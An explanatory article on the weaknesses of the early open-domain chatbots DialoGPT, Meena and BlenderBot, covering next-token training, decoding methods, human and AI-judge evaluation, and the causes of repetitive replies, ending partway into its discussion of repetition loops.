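# Limitations of open-domain chatbots such as DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot: repetition, false facts and weak grounding

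## What were DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot, and how did they produce a reply?

DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot were open-domain chatbots, programs meant to converse on any topic rather than perform a fixed task such as booking a table. Microsoft published DialoGPT in November 2019, Google followed with Meena in January 2020, and Facebook with BlenderBot that April. Each was a large neural network trained on public internet conversations. In short tests, human judges gave the best versions ratings close to those for humans.

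They shared three failures. They repeated themselves, both within and across conversations. They fluently stated falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. They were also weakly grounded, so their replies often had little connection with what the other person had said, the character they were supposed to play, or anything in the world. The developers acknowledged much of this. Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020), the post that launched BlenderBot, lists contradiction, repetition and "hallucinated" knowledge as rare faults of the company's best models. The company expected longer conversations to reveal more of these faults.

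All three failures result at least partly from how these models learn and how a program turns their output into sentences.

### Learning to predict the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, a program feeds it real text and checks the probability it gave, at each position, to the token that actually followed. The negative logarithm of that probability is the error, or loss. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its behaviour) to make the right token a little more probable in that context.

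Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that nobody has to label the training text, because the right answers are already in it. They also describe teacher forcing, which means that during training the model always continues from the true text, however bad its last guess was. In a live conversation it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes.

For a chatbot, the text is a conversation. Call the history H, with tokens x₁ … xₘ, and the reply R, with tokens xₘ₊₁ … xₙ. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, write the probability of the reply as a product with one factor per token:

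p(R | H) = p(xₘ₊₁ | x₁ … xₘ) × p(xₘ₊₂ | x₁ … xₘ₊₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Training raises this product of token probabilities for replies that people actually wrote. The product has no term for truth or for consistency with what the same speaker said five turns earlier. Truth and consistency affect training only to the extent that they make the next token easier to predict.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of real text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, explain it as roughly the number of options the model chooses among at each step. Meena reached 10.2, and the two larger BlenderBot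 models reached 13.3 and 12.2. These figures can't be used to rank the systems because each group measured perplexity on its own text. The smallest BlenderBot scored 25.6, but it used a different dictionary to split text into tokens, so Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, warn against comparing its score with those of the other two BlenderBot models.

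Pre-training is a model's first long round of training, on a huge and loosely selected collection of text. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Meena was only pre-trained, while BlenderBot was also fine-tuned. DialoGPT falls somewhere between, because Microsoft mostly started from GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on web pages, and then continued the training on a very large set of Reddit threads.

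All three systems are transformers, a type of neural network in which the calculation at one position in a text can draw directly on other positions. DialoGPT is a decoder-only model, which treats the history and reply as one text and continues it from left to right. Meena and BlenderBot are encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder turns the history into lists of numbers and a separate decoder uses those lists to write the reply. Most of their layers are in the decoder. Meena has one encoder block and 13 decoder blocks, and the largest BlenderBot has four encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. The difference between decoder-only and encoder-decoder models probably matters little for the failures described here, since both kinds are trained on the same objective and produce one token at a time.

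### From probabilities to a reply

A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token, and decoding turns them into a reply. The program gives the model the conversation, picks a next token, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text until it picks a special token that marks the end. This process doesn't look up facts or check a sentence against earlier ones unless developers add a component to do so.

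The network's raw output is a score for each token, and the scores become probabilities through a formula called softmax. Dividing the scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying the formula makes the result sharper or flatter:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 the probabilities flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Lowering the temperature increases the most likely token's lead but doesn't change the order of the tokens.

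Greedy search picks the most probable token at each step. This is simple, but it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose the first word is "Yes" with probability 0.6 or "No" with probability 0.4. The most likely word after "Yes" has probability 0.3, while "thanks" follows "No" with probability 0.9. Greedy search starts with "Yes" and produces a reply with probability 0.18, although "No thanks" has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by tracking several partial replies at once. At each step it extends all of them with every possible token, scores the results, and keeps the best few. With a beam of two, it would have found "No thanks".

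Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability instead of searching for the best reply. This makes replies more varied, but it sometimes picks a token that doesn't fit. Thousands of tokens in the vocabulary would be odd in any given place, and although each is very improbable, their combined probability matters. If the odd tokens share 5 per cent of the probability at every step, a reply of 20 tokens has about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one. Top-k sampling reduces this risk by keeping only the k most probable tokens and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. In the three-token example, with k set to 2 and the temperature at 1, the third token is dropped and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

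Temperature involves a similar trade-off. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), high temperatures favour rare but relevant words, such as names, but may also give too much weight to wrong ones, while low temperatures favour common words, which are safer but less informative. The Meena team chose a method called sample-and-rank, which randomly samples 20 complete replies and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability.

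They illustrated the choice with one question, "Why do you like the ocean?" The ten best replies from beam search were all variants of two answers, one of them "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling from the same model gave ten quite different answers, including a livelier one with invented details about a recent move to Hawaii and a college course in marine biology. Because the underlying model was the same, the example shows how much of a chatbot's apparent character comes from the decoder. A single question proves little about beam search in general, however. Roller and colleagues found no significant difference between beam search and two sampling methods once they forced beam search to produce replies of at least 20 tokens.

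### The three systems compared

In the table, M stands for million and B for billion.

| | DialoGPT | Meena | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and date | Microsoft, November 2019 | Google, January 2020 | Facebook, April 2020 |
| Parameters | 117M, 345M and 762M | 2.6B | 90M, 2.7B and 9.4B |
| Layout | Decoder-only, built on GPT-2 | Encoder-decoder | Encoder-decoder |
| Training text | 147M Reddit exchanges from 2005 to 2017 (1.8B words) | 40B words of social media conversations | 1.5B Reddit comments, up to July 2019 |
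| Later fine-tuning | None | None | Four sets of crowdworker conversations |
| History | Training examples of at most 200 words, reply included | Up to seven turns, within 128 tokens | 128 tokens in the 2.7B and 9.4B models |
| Decoding in the developers' tests | Top-k sampling or beam search | Sample-and-rank with 20 candidates | Beam search, ten partial replies, at least 20 tokens |
| Release | Models and training code, no decoder | None | Models, code and fine-tuning data |

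The three groups obtained their conversations in much the same way. On a site such as Reddit, a post and its replies form a tree, and any path down the tree reads like a dialogue, though several people may speak along it, each with a different job, home and set of opinions. Roller and colleagues note that their Reddit data consists of group discussions rather than direct two-way talk. This was one reason they later fine-tuned BlenderBot on the four Blended Skill Talk (BST) tasks, in which paid crowdworkers had talked in pairs.

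All three groups also cleaned the data, anticipating some of the problems the models later had. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that repeated words, replies made up almost entirely of very common three-word sequences, and whole sections of Reddit known for offensive content. The Meena team removed any message that occurred more than 100 times, and any that overlapped heavily with the message it answered. The models still repeated themselves, even though the developers had removed much of the crudest repetition before training.

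Filtering did not remove all the offensive material either, and Zhang and colleagues withheld DialoGPT's decoder, the code that generates replies, because of "occasional toxic outputs". Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), the project's web page, states that the company provides only the model and leaves the decoder to the user. Outsiders soon wrote their own, and by January 2020 Microsoft was listing several of them beside its code. The results of a DialoGPT test therefore depend partly on the decoder used. To compare DialoGPT with Meena, for instance, Adiwardana and colleagues at Google had to write a decoder from Microsoft's published description, and they could not reproduce the re-ranking step that Microsoft used in some of its own tests.

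Google never released Meena. Adiwardana and Luong cited unsolved problems of safety and bias, but said the company might make the model available in the following months. Outside researchers had to work from conversation logs that Google had published. Facebook released BlenderBot openly, arguing that this was the most reliable way to find out what the models could and could not do. Anyone with a 16 GB graphics card could run the 2.7B model, while the 9.4B model needed two 32 GB cards.

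### A short window, and no facts outside the weights

One limit that recurs in studies of these systems' failures is the length of the conversation history they can use. Meena's encoder accepts at most 128 tokens, or about 84 words, based on the ratio in its training text of 61 billion tokens to 40 billion words. The history is also capped at seven turns, which Adiwardana and Luong explain as a compromise, since longer histories take up more memory during training.

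Roller and colleagues also give 128 tokens as a hard limit for BlenderBot. The fine-tuning commands they published with the models set this limit for the 2.7B and 9.4B versions, but set it to 512 tokens for the 90M version. In tests with crowdworkers, the 2.7B model's replies averaged 21 tokens and its human partners' messages 16, so the window had room for about seven turns, or slightly fewer because it also had to hold a two-sentence description of the bot's character. The model calculated each reply using only the text in the window, and nothing carried over from one conversation to the next.

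The other limit concerns facts. A plain model of this kind has no source of them except its weights, which training has shaped to predict text and which do not change during a conversation. Often this works. DialoGPT named George Washington as the first president of the United States and put the boiling point of water at about 212 degrees Fahrenheit. But among the sample exchanges that Microsoft published is a question about who won the 2018 World Cup, to which DialoGPT replied, "Germany, I believe." France won it. The training data stopped in 2017, when Germany was still the reigning champion, so no amount of skill at prediction could have supplied the answer reliably. The model produced a fluent reply anyway, by the same process that had produced the correct ones. (Facebook also built experimental versions of BlenderBot that fetched a sentence from Wikipedia before answering. Those are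 not plain models in this sense.)

### What replaced them

Newer systems soon replaced all three. Facebook, later renamed Meta, released BlenderBot 2 in 2021 and BlenderBot 3 in 2022, with web search and long-term memory. Google enlarged Meena into LaMDA, which had up to 137 billion parameters and could use outside tools. LaMDA ran the first version of Google's public chatbot, Bard, in 2023. Microsoft stopped maintaining DialoGPT and directs users to its successor, GODEL. For the general public, OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, displaced this generation of chatbots.

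Newer systems keep much of the older design. Jurafsky and Martin describe current models such as GPT, Claude and Llama as decoder-only networks, like DialoGPT, that are still pre-trained to predict the next token. Sampling, usually with an adjusted temperature, remains the most common way of decoding them. Two more stages of training now follow pre-training. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with good responses, which is similar to BlenderBot's fine-tuning but more ambitious. In preference alignment, it learns to produce the kind of answer that people preferred when shown two. None of the three older chatbots had a stage like this. The context window has also grown, from 128 tokens to tens of thousands.

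## How were these chatbots tested, and what did the tests miss?

A casual remark such as "What are you doing tonight?", an example from *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), has many good replies that share hardly a word. Machine translation researchers score a program by how closely its words match a reference text, but such scores are a poor measure of quality in conversation. When Microsoft tested DialoGPT on a set of Reddit conversations using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, the 345M model with beam search scored 7.9 per cent and real human replies scored 7.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argued that this did not make the model better than people at conversation, because a trained model tends towards the middle of all the plausible replies, while any one person's reply may be far from everyone else's.

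All three developers relied mainly on human judges. But they asked the judges different questions about different amounts of conversation, so "close to human" means something different for each system.

### DialoGPT: one reply at a time

Microsoft took 2,000 messages from its Reddit test set and showed three judges a pair of replies to each. The judges chose which reply was more relevant, which was more informative, and which was more likely to have come from a person. On relevance, 45 per cent of the 6,000 judgments favoured the 345M version of DialoGPT and 47 per cent favoured the human reply, with the rest neutral. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Human replies had small but statistically significant leads on informativeness (51 to 45 per cent) and human-likeness (50 to 45 per cent).

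One variant of DialoGPT beat the human replies by 48 to 43 on relevance and 50 to 46 on the other two questions. It generated 16 candidate replies and kept the one that made the earlier message easiest for a second model to guess. Microsoft had trained this second model to guess the earlier message from the reply. A reply such as "I don't know" could follow almost any message, so it ranked low.

The human replies in this test were Reddit comments, judged by people outside the communities they were written for. Zhang and colleagues explained the model's win by noting that many of these replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes that the judges did not know. One judge protested that the meme "I was today years old when I realized this" did not sound human.

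Li and colleagues point out that judges who see only a single reply can't tell whether a model repeats itself across turns. There is some evidence that this mattered for DialoGPT. On relevance, Microsoft's judges preferred the 345M and 762M models equally often, at 45 per cent each. When Adiwardana and colleagues at Google tried both models in longer conversations, the smaller one seemed noticeably worse, and they used the larger one for their comparison with Meena.

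### Meena: two questions about every reply

Google asked crowdworkers to label each reply within a conversation. They first decided whether the reply made sense in context. A reply failed if it was confusing, illogical, out of place or factually wrong, and it then also counted as not specific. If the reply made sense, they decided whether it was specific to that conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit many other remarks, whereas an answer that mentions Roger Federer is specific.

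The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the mean of the two percentages:

SSA = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot to show why their score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), needed both measures. GenericBot answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of 1,477 short contexts, judges found 70 per cent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 per cent of DialoGPT's. None of GenericBot's replies was specific, so its SSA was (70 + 0) / 2 = 35 per cent, which is a useful baseline for reading other scores. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39 per cent of the time, which gave it an SSA of 51 per cent.

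The main results came from live chats in which the bot opened with "Hi!" and a crowdworker talked with it about anything for 14 to 28 turns, counting both speakers. DialoGPT scored 48 per cent and the basic version of Meena 72. The full version of Meena, which used the same trained model with top-k sampling and a filter that removed repetitive replies, scored 79. Conversations between people scored 86, with judges finding 97 per cent of the human turns sensible but only 75 per cent specific.

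These figures are less precise than they look. In the tests on fixed contexts, agreement among the workers averaged 76 per cent on sensibleness and 66 per cent on specificity. Google also tested DialoGPT with a decoder built in-house and no reranking. Microsoft's judges had preferred reranked replies to those of the plain 345M model by 52 to 40 on relevance, so DialoGPT's score of 48 per cent may understate its ability.

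Adiwardana and colleagues cautioned that conversations of this length may give too much weight to greetings and goodbyes, and may be too short to reach deeper topics or test memory. SSA also does not measure empathy. Roller and colleagues at Facebook pointed out that the people chatting with Meena knew which system they were talking to, since some logs contain the greeting "Hi Meena!". Google had not released the exact wording of its questions, which made the test hard to repeat.

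### BlenderBot: two whole conversations side by side

Facebook tested BlenderBot with ACUTE-Eval, which Li and colleagues had introduced the year before. In this method, researchers first collect conversations between people and each chatbot. A new judge then reads two complete conversations side by side, with the chatbots' turns in colour and their human partners' in grey, and picks the better speaker. BlenderBot's judges answered two questions: "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which measures engagingness, and "Which speaker sounds more human?", which measures humanness.

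Li and colleagues had judges choose between two chatbots' transcripts because rating scales are inconsistent. Some judges give higher marks than others, and the first system a judge sees affects the marks for the next. A score of 3 out of 4 in one paper therefore can't be compared with a 3 in another. Forcing a choice avoids much of this inconsistency. It also lets researchers reuse old transcripts, which is how Facebook could compare BlenderBot with the unreleased Meena.

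The wording of the question affects how much judges agree. Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings on about 20 judges each, using pairs of conversations in which the human was clearly better. When asked which speaker was interesting and which was boring, 87 per cent of judges agreed, compared with 70 per cent when asked only which was "more boring to talk to". The researchers kept the wordings with the highest agreement.

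Roller and colleagues collected 100 crowdworker conversations for each version of BlenderBot. The table gives the percentage of judgments each system won. The human conversations in the last column are those Google collected among its employees for the Meena study.

| System | Engagingness against Meena | Humanness against Meena | Engagingness against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 90M | 61 | 59 | 42 |
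| BlenderBot 2.7B | 75 | 65 | 49 |
| BlenderBot 2.7B, no minimum length | 50 | 46 | 21 |
| BlenderBot 9.4B | 67 | 66 | 45 |
| Meena | – | – | 28 |

BlenderBot's best-known results are those of its 2.7B model, which beat Meena by 75 to 25 on engagingness and 65 to 35 on humanness, and nearly matched people at 49 to 51. The row below it shows the same model without the 20-token minimum on reply length. Removing the minimum erased the lead over Meena and cut the score against humans from 49 to 21. Replies averaged 21 tokens with the minimum and under 10 without it, compared with 10 for Meena and 18 for people. Much of BlenderBot's advantage therefore seems to come from its longer replies.

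### Why the near-tie with humans meant less than it seemed

Roller and colleagues wrote that they were nowhere near as close to solving open-domain conversation as the 49 to 51 result against humans would suggest. One reason for caution is that the test was too small to distinguish a tie from a moderate loss, since the smallest model's 42 to 58 loss to humans was not statistically significant either.

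Roller and colleagues thought the conversations used to test BlenderBot hid some of its flaws. Each began with "Hi!" and lasted about 14 turns, seven from each speaker, and people mostly used them to get acquainted. They rarely went far enough into a subject to need a hard fact, and when a subject did get deeper, BlenderBot often changed it. The researchers could fairly easily lead the model into factual errors when they tried, but such errors were rare in the crowdworkers' chats. Judges read each chat separately, so they could not notice how often the bot asked different people the same questions, such as whether they had any hobbies. Two experimental versions, one trained to avoid overused phrases and one that drew on Wikipedia, were rated no more engaging, and the researchers attributed this partly to the test.

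The researchers also tested longer chats to look for problems that short ones might miss. They collected 100 conversations of 28 turns and compared the second halves with the ordinary short chats. Quality did not drop significantly, and they suggested that either 28 turns is still too short or a judge has to assess the whole conversation at once. The second explanation probably accounts for at least some of the result, because a judge who sees only turns 15 to 28 can't tell that the bot is repeating turn 3 or contradicting turn 5. But reading whole long conversations is hard for someone who took no part in them, and the researchers doubted that their method would work for this.

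Whether BlenderBot reached "human level" also depended on which humans it was compared with. It lost narrowly to conversations between Google employees, who may have known each other and whose chats were often lively. The same model beat conversations between crowdworkers who were strangers by 56 to 44, although this result was not significant. When Roller and colleagues compared the two groups of people directly, the employees beat the crowdworkers by 56 to 44 on engagingness and 59 to 41 on humanness.

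Two years later, Facebook's researchers were still looking for a better method. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of using crowdworkers to evaluate chatbots and found that the best one depended on which models they were comparing.

### Does lower perplexity make a better conversationalist?

Human tests are slow and expensive, so a measure that a computer could calculate would be useful. Adiwardana and colleagues at Google thought perplexity could serve as one. They trained many versions of Meena, with different numbers of layers and training steps, and plotted each version's SSA in live chats against its perplexity. The points lay close to a straight line, and differences in perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in SSA (R² = 0.93). They suggested that a model might reach the human score of 86 per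 cent if perplexity kept falling, though they did not know whether the trend would continue.

Lower perplexity did not make BlenderBot more engaging. Its 9.4B model had a lower perplexity than its 2.7B model but did worse on engagingness against both Meena and humans. When Roller and colleagues compared the two directly, judges preferred the smaller model 56 per cent of the time. The two were about equal on humanness.

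The two groups' findings on perplexity are compatible. Every version of Meena in the plot learned from the same data and used the same decoding, so little besides the quality of prediction could vary. Roller and colleagues accept that perplexity tracks human ratings under those conditions. The link can break when the decoding changes. Setting a minimum reply length raised BlenderBot's score against humans from 21 to 49 without changing its perplexity. Google's results include a smaller example, in which decoding and filtering raised Meena's score from 72 to 79 without better prediction. The two groups also measured different things, and a reply can be sensible and specific without making anyone want to continue talking. Perplexity is a reasonable guide for choosing between similar models, but it can't replace a test of conversation.

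### The open-domain paradox

Google and Facebook gave their testers no topic because they wanted the conversations to be open. *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (Skantze and Doğruöz, 2023) argues that, paradoxically, this narrowed the conversations. Its argument starts from common ground, the psychologist Herbert Clark's term for the knowledge and assumptions that two speakers share, including why they are talking. People plan trips, break bad news or ask favours because their situation calls for it. Two strangers with an empty text box and no purpose are left with little but small talk. Human conversation varies because people talk in many specific situations, so removing the situation also removes the variety.

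*How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (Doğruöz and Skantze, 2022), a study presented in 2021, used a list of 39 kinds of everyday talk that earlier researchers had drawn from the conversation diaries of 48 students. Two annotators sorted 50 of Google's published Meena chats by kind, and both labelled 44 of them small talk. They then sorted 50 of the chats between Google employees, and 49 were small talk. The second figure matters more because it means the set-up produced small talk even when both speakers were human, so people weren't just keeping things simple for a machine.

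Small talk is also an easy test, because people tolerate sudden changes of subject and nobody has to keep a goal in mind for long. To test BlenderBot beyond small talk, Doğruöz and Skantze had one tester try 16 kinds of talk with the 2.7B model, and then with a human stranger who did not know the purpose of the study. When the tester proposed deciding together how to spend 1,000 dollars, BlenderBot said that this sounded good and asked about hobbies. It planned to buy a video game, suggested getting a cashier's check when asked how to split the money, and ended up talking about its cat. In another chat, it agreed to do the tester's grocery shopping as a favour, then offered to take the tester to the shop to choose the groceries.

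Five judges compared each pair of conversations on a scale from −3 (definitely the chatbot) to 3 (definitely the human). When asked which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation, they favoured the human in 15 of the 16 categories. The exception was persuasion, where the average score was zero. For breaking bad news and discussing recent events, all five judges gave the human the maximum score.

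Doğruöz and Skantze conclude that BlenderBot gets considerably worse outside small talk, but their own table only partly supports this. The judges preferred the human by an average of 1.8 points in small talk, and by 1.9 across all 16 categories, including small talk. If BlenderBot did small talk as well as people, the first figure should have been near zero, so some of the gap between this result and Facebook's 49 to 51 must have a cause other than the kind of talk. The study had a single tester, who knew which partner was the chatbot and had instructions to persist with the topic when the replies stopped making sense. The experiment is good evidence that a determined partner exposes incoherence that a casual one lets pass, but weaker evidence about which kinds of talk are hardest.

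Skantze and Doğruöz propose giving both the tester and the chatbot a description of a situation with a purpose. They admit that paid workers acting out a scene may not care much how it ends.

### How researchers test chat in 2025 and 2026

Direct human comparison is still used, on a much larger scale than before. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) still treats human preference as an important reference for checking automated methods. But much routine testing now uses a language model as the judge. According to *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), practical systems often run automated judges continuously while people audit samples of the results.

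An AI judge can apply a more detailed marking scheme than a crowdworker who answers two questions. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests assistants that call outside tools. Its AI judge grades each dialogue for correctness, consistency, relevance, efficiency and adaptability, and separately decides whether the assistant met each of the user's requests. It also checks the assistant's claims against what the tools returned. Meena's judges had only their common sense to rely on, so they could easily miss a plausible but made-up claim.

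AI judges agree with people fairly well on ordinary questions of quality. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) traces the use of such judges to work in 2023 in which GPT-4 matched human judgments in English more than 80 per cent of the time. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of multi-turn chat, one of the researchers checked 80 of the AI judge's comparisons and agreed with 74. Agreement depends on the subject, though. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), AI judges tracked human ratings of tone and empathy well, but their ratings called for more caution on fine ethical distinctions, where people also agreed less with each other.

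The judges also have systematic biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several from earlier studies. Judges may favour an answer for its position, length or emotional tone, and they tend to prefer their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this last bias by having eight models rank their own and one another's answers to medical questions. All eight favoured their own answers, including models whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The preference for long answers is a familiar problem, given how much BlenderBot gained from a minimum length.

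Some of these biases have simple countermeasures. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice with the order swapped and, if the verdict changes, declaring a tie or asking a person to decide. It also suggests telling the judge to penalise needless length and supplying a reference answer where one exists. *SIT-Eval* (2026) first tests its judge on dialogues whose correct verdict is known. Swapping the order does not correct self-preference, so a model that grades its own replies may still favour them.

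Language models increasingly play the user as well. Li and colleagues had already saved money by having people judge a chatbot's conversations with itself, and Facebook chose many of BlenderBot's settings that way. Newer simulators imitate a person with a task, which gives the conversation some of the purpose that chats starting with "Hi!" lacked. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) checked such simulators against 909 real conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. Ratings from the best simulators had a correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, which is useful for ranking assistants but well short of replacing people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users tend not to create the friction that real people do, so tests that rely on them may be too optimistic.

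Testers have also begun to separate a model's trouble with conversation from its general weakness. Current models score so well on older multi-turn tests that the scores no longer differ much between models. *TurnWise* (2026) therefore compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation with a strong model's reply to the same request made in a single message. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) instead adapted the test to the chatbot, using a program that learned from each reply what to try next. The program found many failures in tasks where fixed test conversations had found few or none.

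## Why do these chatbots repeat themselves?

Short tests missed much of the repetition in these chatbots, and the best evidence for it comes from researchers who later counted it in the chatbots' output. They found four kinds: a model could get stuck in a loop inside a single reply, give nearly the same reply turn after turn, use the same stock phrases with everyone, or copy what its partner had just said. The evidence is stronger for some kinds than for others, and their causes partly differ.

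### Four kinds of repetition

The clearest loops within a single text come from GPT-2, the model on which Microsoft built DialoGPT. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the 762M version of GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages of web text for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy search produced repetitive continuations 74 per cent of the time and beam search with 16 partial texts 29 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for text written by people. One beam-search story about unicorns in the Andes ended by repeating the name of Mexico's national university over and over.

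A chatbot's reply of 10 or 20 tokens leaves much less room for a loop than a longer text does. In Meena, the fault looked more like a sentence that repeated and contradicted itself, as in "I like pizza, but I don't like it". Adiwardana and colleagues often saw this in versions with worse perplexity, but far less often in Meena (base), the version that predicted text best.

Better prediction did not eliminate cross-turn repetition, in which a reply largely repeats an earlier turn. About a third of the live conversations with Meena (base) contained it towards the end. In one, the user asked whether Meena had ever been to India, and Meena replied that it hadn't but would love to go. It gave much the same answer about Japan and then Paris. When the user asked, "are you lying to me?", Meena answered, "I'd love to go to Japan too." It then gave versions of that sentence in reply to the user's complaints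 and to the question "where else?" In another conversation, Meena told a joke about a scarecrow who was "outstanding in his field", then used the same punchline for a chicken and a mouse. Adiwardana and colleagues chose these two conversations because they were particularly bad, so they don't show how severe the repetition usually is.

Stock phrases become noticeable only across many conversations. Roller and colleagues counted how often the 2.7B BlenderBot used its most common three-word sequences in 100 conversations with crowdworkers, and compared those counts with counts from the same number of human utterances.

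| Phrase | BlenderBot | People |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have | 110 | 6 |
| a lot of | 74 | 14 |
| you like to | 54 | 1 |
| What kind of | 45 | 4 |
| lot of fun | 39 | 0 |
| have any hobbies | 34 | 0 |

The first and last rows overlap because "Do you have any hobbies?" counts towards both. With about seven BlenderBot replies per conversation, "Do you have" came up roughly once in every six replies. A stranger can reasonably ask about hobbies once, but Roller and colleagues expected BlenderBot to become dull over days or weeks of use.

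Roller and colleagues also noticed that BlenderBot copied its partner. If the user mentioned having a dog, BlenderBot tended to say that it had one too and loved walking it, and that it liked the same bands as the user. This repeats content more than wording, so a rule that blocks repeated word sequences can easily miss it. They found the copying in their examples of failure, in the conversations they had picked as successes, and in Meena's published logs. They gave no count, which makes this the least well measured of the four. They also conceded that a partner who agrees with everything can be engaging, and thought their own test was unlikely to penalise this behaviour.

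### The "I don't know" problem

Researchers had seen a simpler kind of dull reply several years earlier. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained an older type of neural network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles, then used a very wide beam search to find its most probable replies. "I don't know" ranked first for "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?"

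For the question about age, the tokens of "I don't know" had an average log probability of −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five". That is a typical probability of about 0.45 per token for the evasive answer and 0.19 for the informative one. Yet the phrase appeared in only 0.45 per cent of the sentences in the training data, though that is a high rate for any one phrase.

A reply that few people give can still be the most probable one. Suppose 4 per cent of people answer "How old are you?" with "I don't know", and the other 96 per cent give their age, spread evenly over 60 ages. Each age then has a probability of 1.6 per cent, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply. There are many possible informative replies, so each one can be less probable than one of the few evasive replies that fit almost anywhere.

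*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that "I don't know" is a likely reply to most questions, but someone who saw only that reply would have little chance of guessing the question. Ordinary training scores a reply only by how probable it is given the message, so it doesn't favor replies that are specific to that message.

Li, Galley and colleagues blamed this training objective, and Zhang and colleagues similarly described DialoGPT's training as "averaging out" the many replies that could follow a message. The age example suggests that decoding also causes much of the problem. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would give "I don't know" a probability of 4 per cent, so sampling would produce it 4 per cent of the time, while searching for the most probable reply would produce it every time.

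When Google's researchers ran DialoGPT with top-k sampling (k = 10), their impression from the transcripts was that it still favoured short, generic replies. Limiting the choice to the ten most likely tokens at each step excludes many specific words along with the odd ones. Microsoft had also filtered the blandest replies out of the training data, but evidently that did not fully solve the problem either.

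### Why the most probable text is dull

Meena, a much better model, shows the same effect in its two sets of answers to "Why do you like the ocean?" The beam search replies all reused most of the user's question, and the highest-ranked was "Why don't you like the ocean?" The livelier sampled answers all had lower scores.

Adiwardana and colleagues reported scores between −1.70 and −3.31 for the ten beam-search replies and between −12.98 and −17.90 for the sampled ones. They described both sets as average log probabilities per token, but the sampled scores are too low to be that, since guessing blindly among Meena's 8,000 or so tokens would average about −9. The size of the gap is therefore unreliable, but its direction is expected because beam search looks for probable text.

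GPT-2 assigns far higher probability to the repetitive text that beam search produces than to text written by people. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.5 for beam search text and 12.4 for human text, where lower perplexity means that the model gives the text a higher probability. The repetition therefore did not result from beam search failing to find probable text.

Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the problem comes from the nature of language. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they argued that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps moving from predictable words to less predictable but more informative ones. If they are right, choosing the most probable text would work poorly even with a perfect model. They also doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve it.

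The evidence links repetition more clearly to weaker models than to beam search. Sentences that repeated themselves became rarer as Meena's perplexity fell, and research from 2024 found that repetition is more typical of smaller models, while larger models more often make up an answer when uncertain. Beam search also did less harm to BlenderBot than the results for GPT-2 would suggest. The comparison is limited, though, because BlenderBot wrote short replies to another speaker's messages, with rules against repeating phrases, while GPT-2 continued a text by itself for up to 200 tokens.

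The likelihood explanation also applies to Meena's sample-and-rank method, which generates random samples and keeps the most probable one. When Adiwardana and colleagues raised the number of samples from 20 to 400, which brings the chosen reply closer to the most probable reply overall, judges found the replies less sensible.

### How one repeat leads to the next

Blandness alone does not explain why a model gets stuck, since the model could follow one dull sentence with a different one. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated, and Xu, Liu and colleagues set out to measure this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022).

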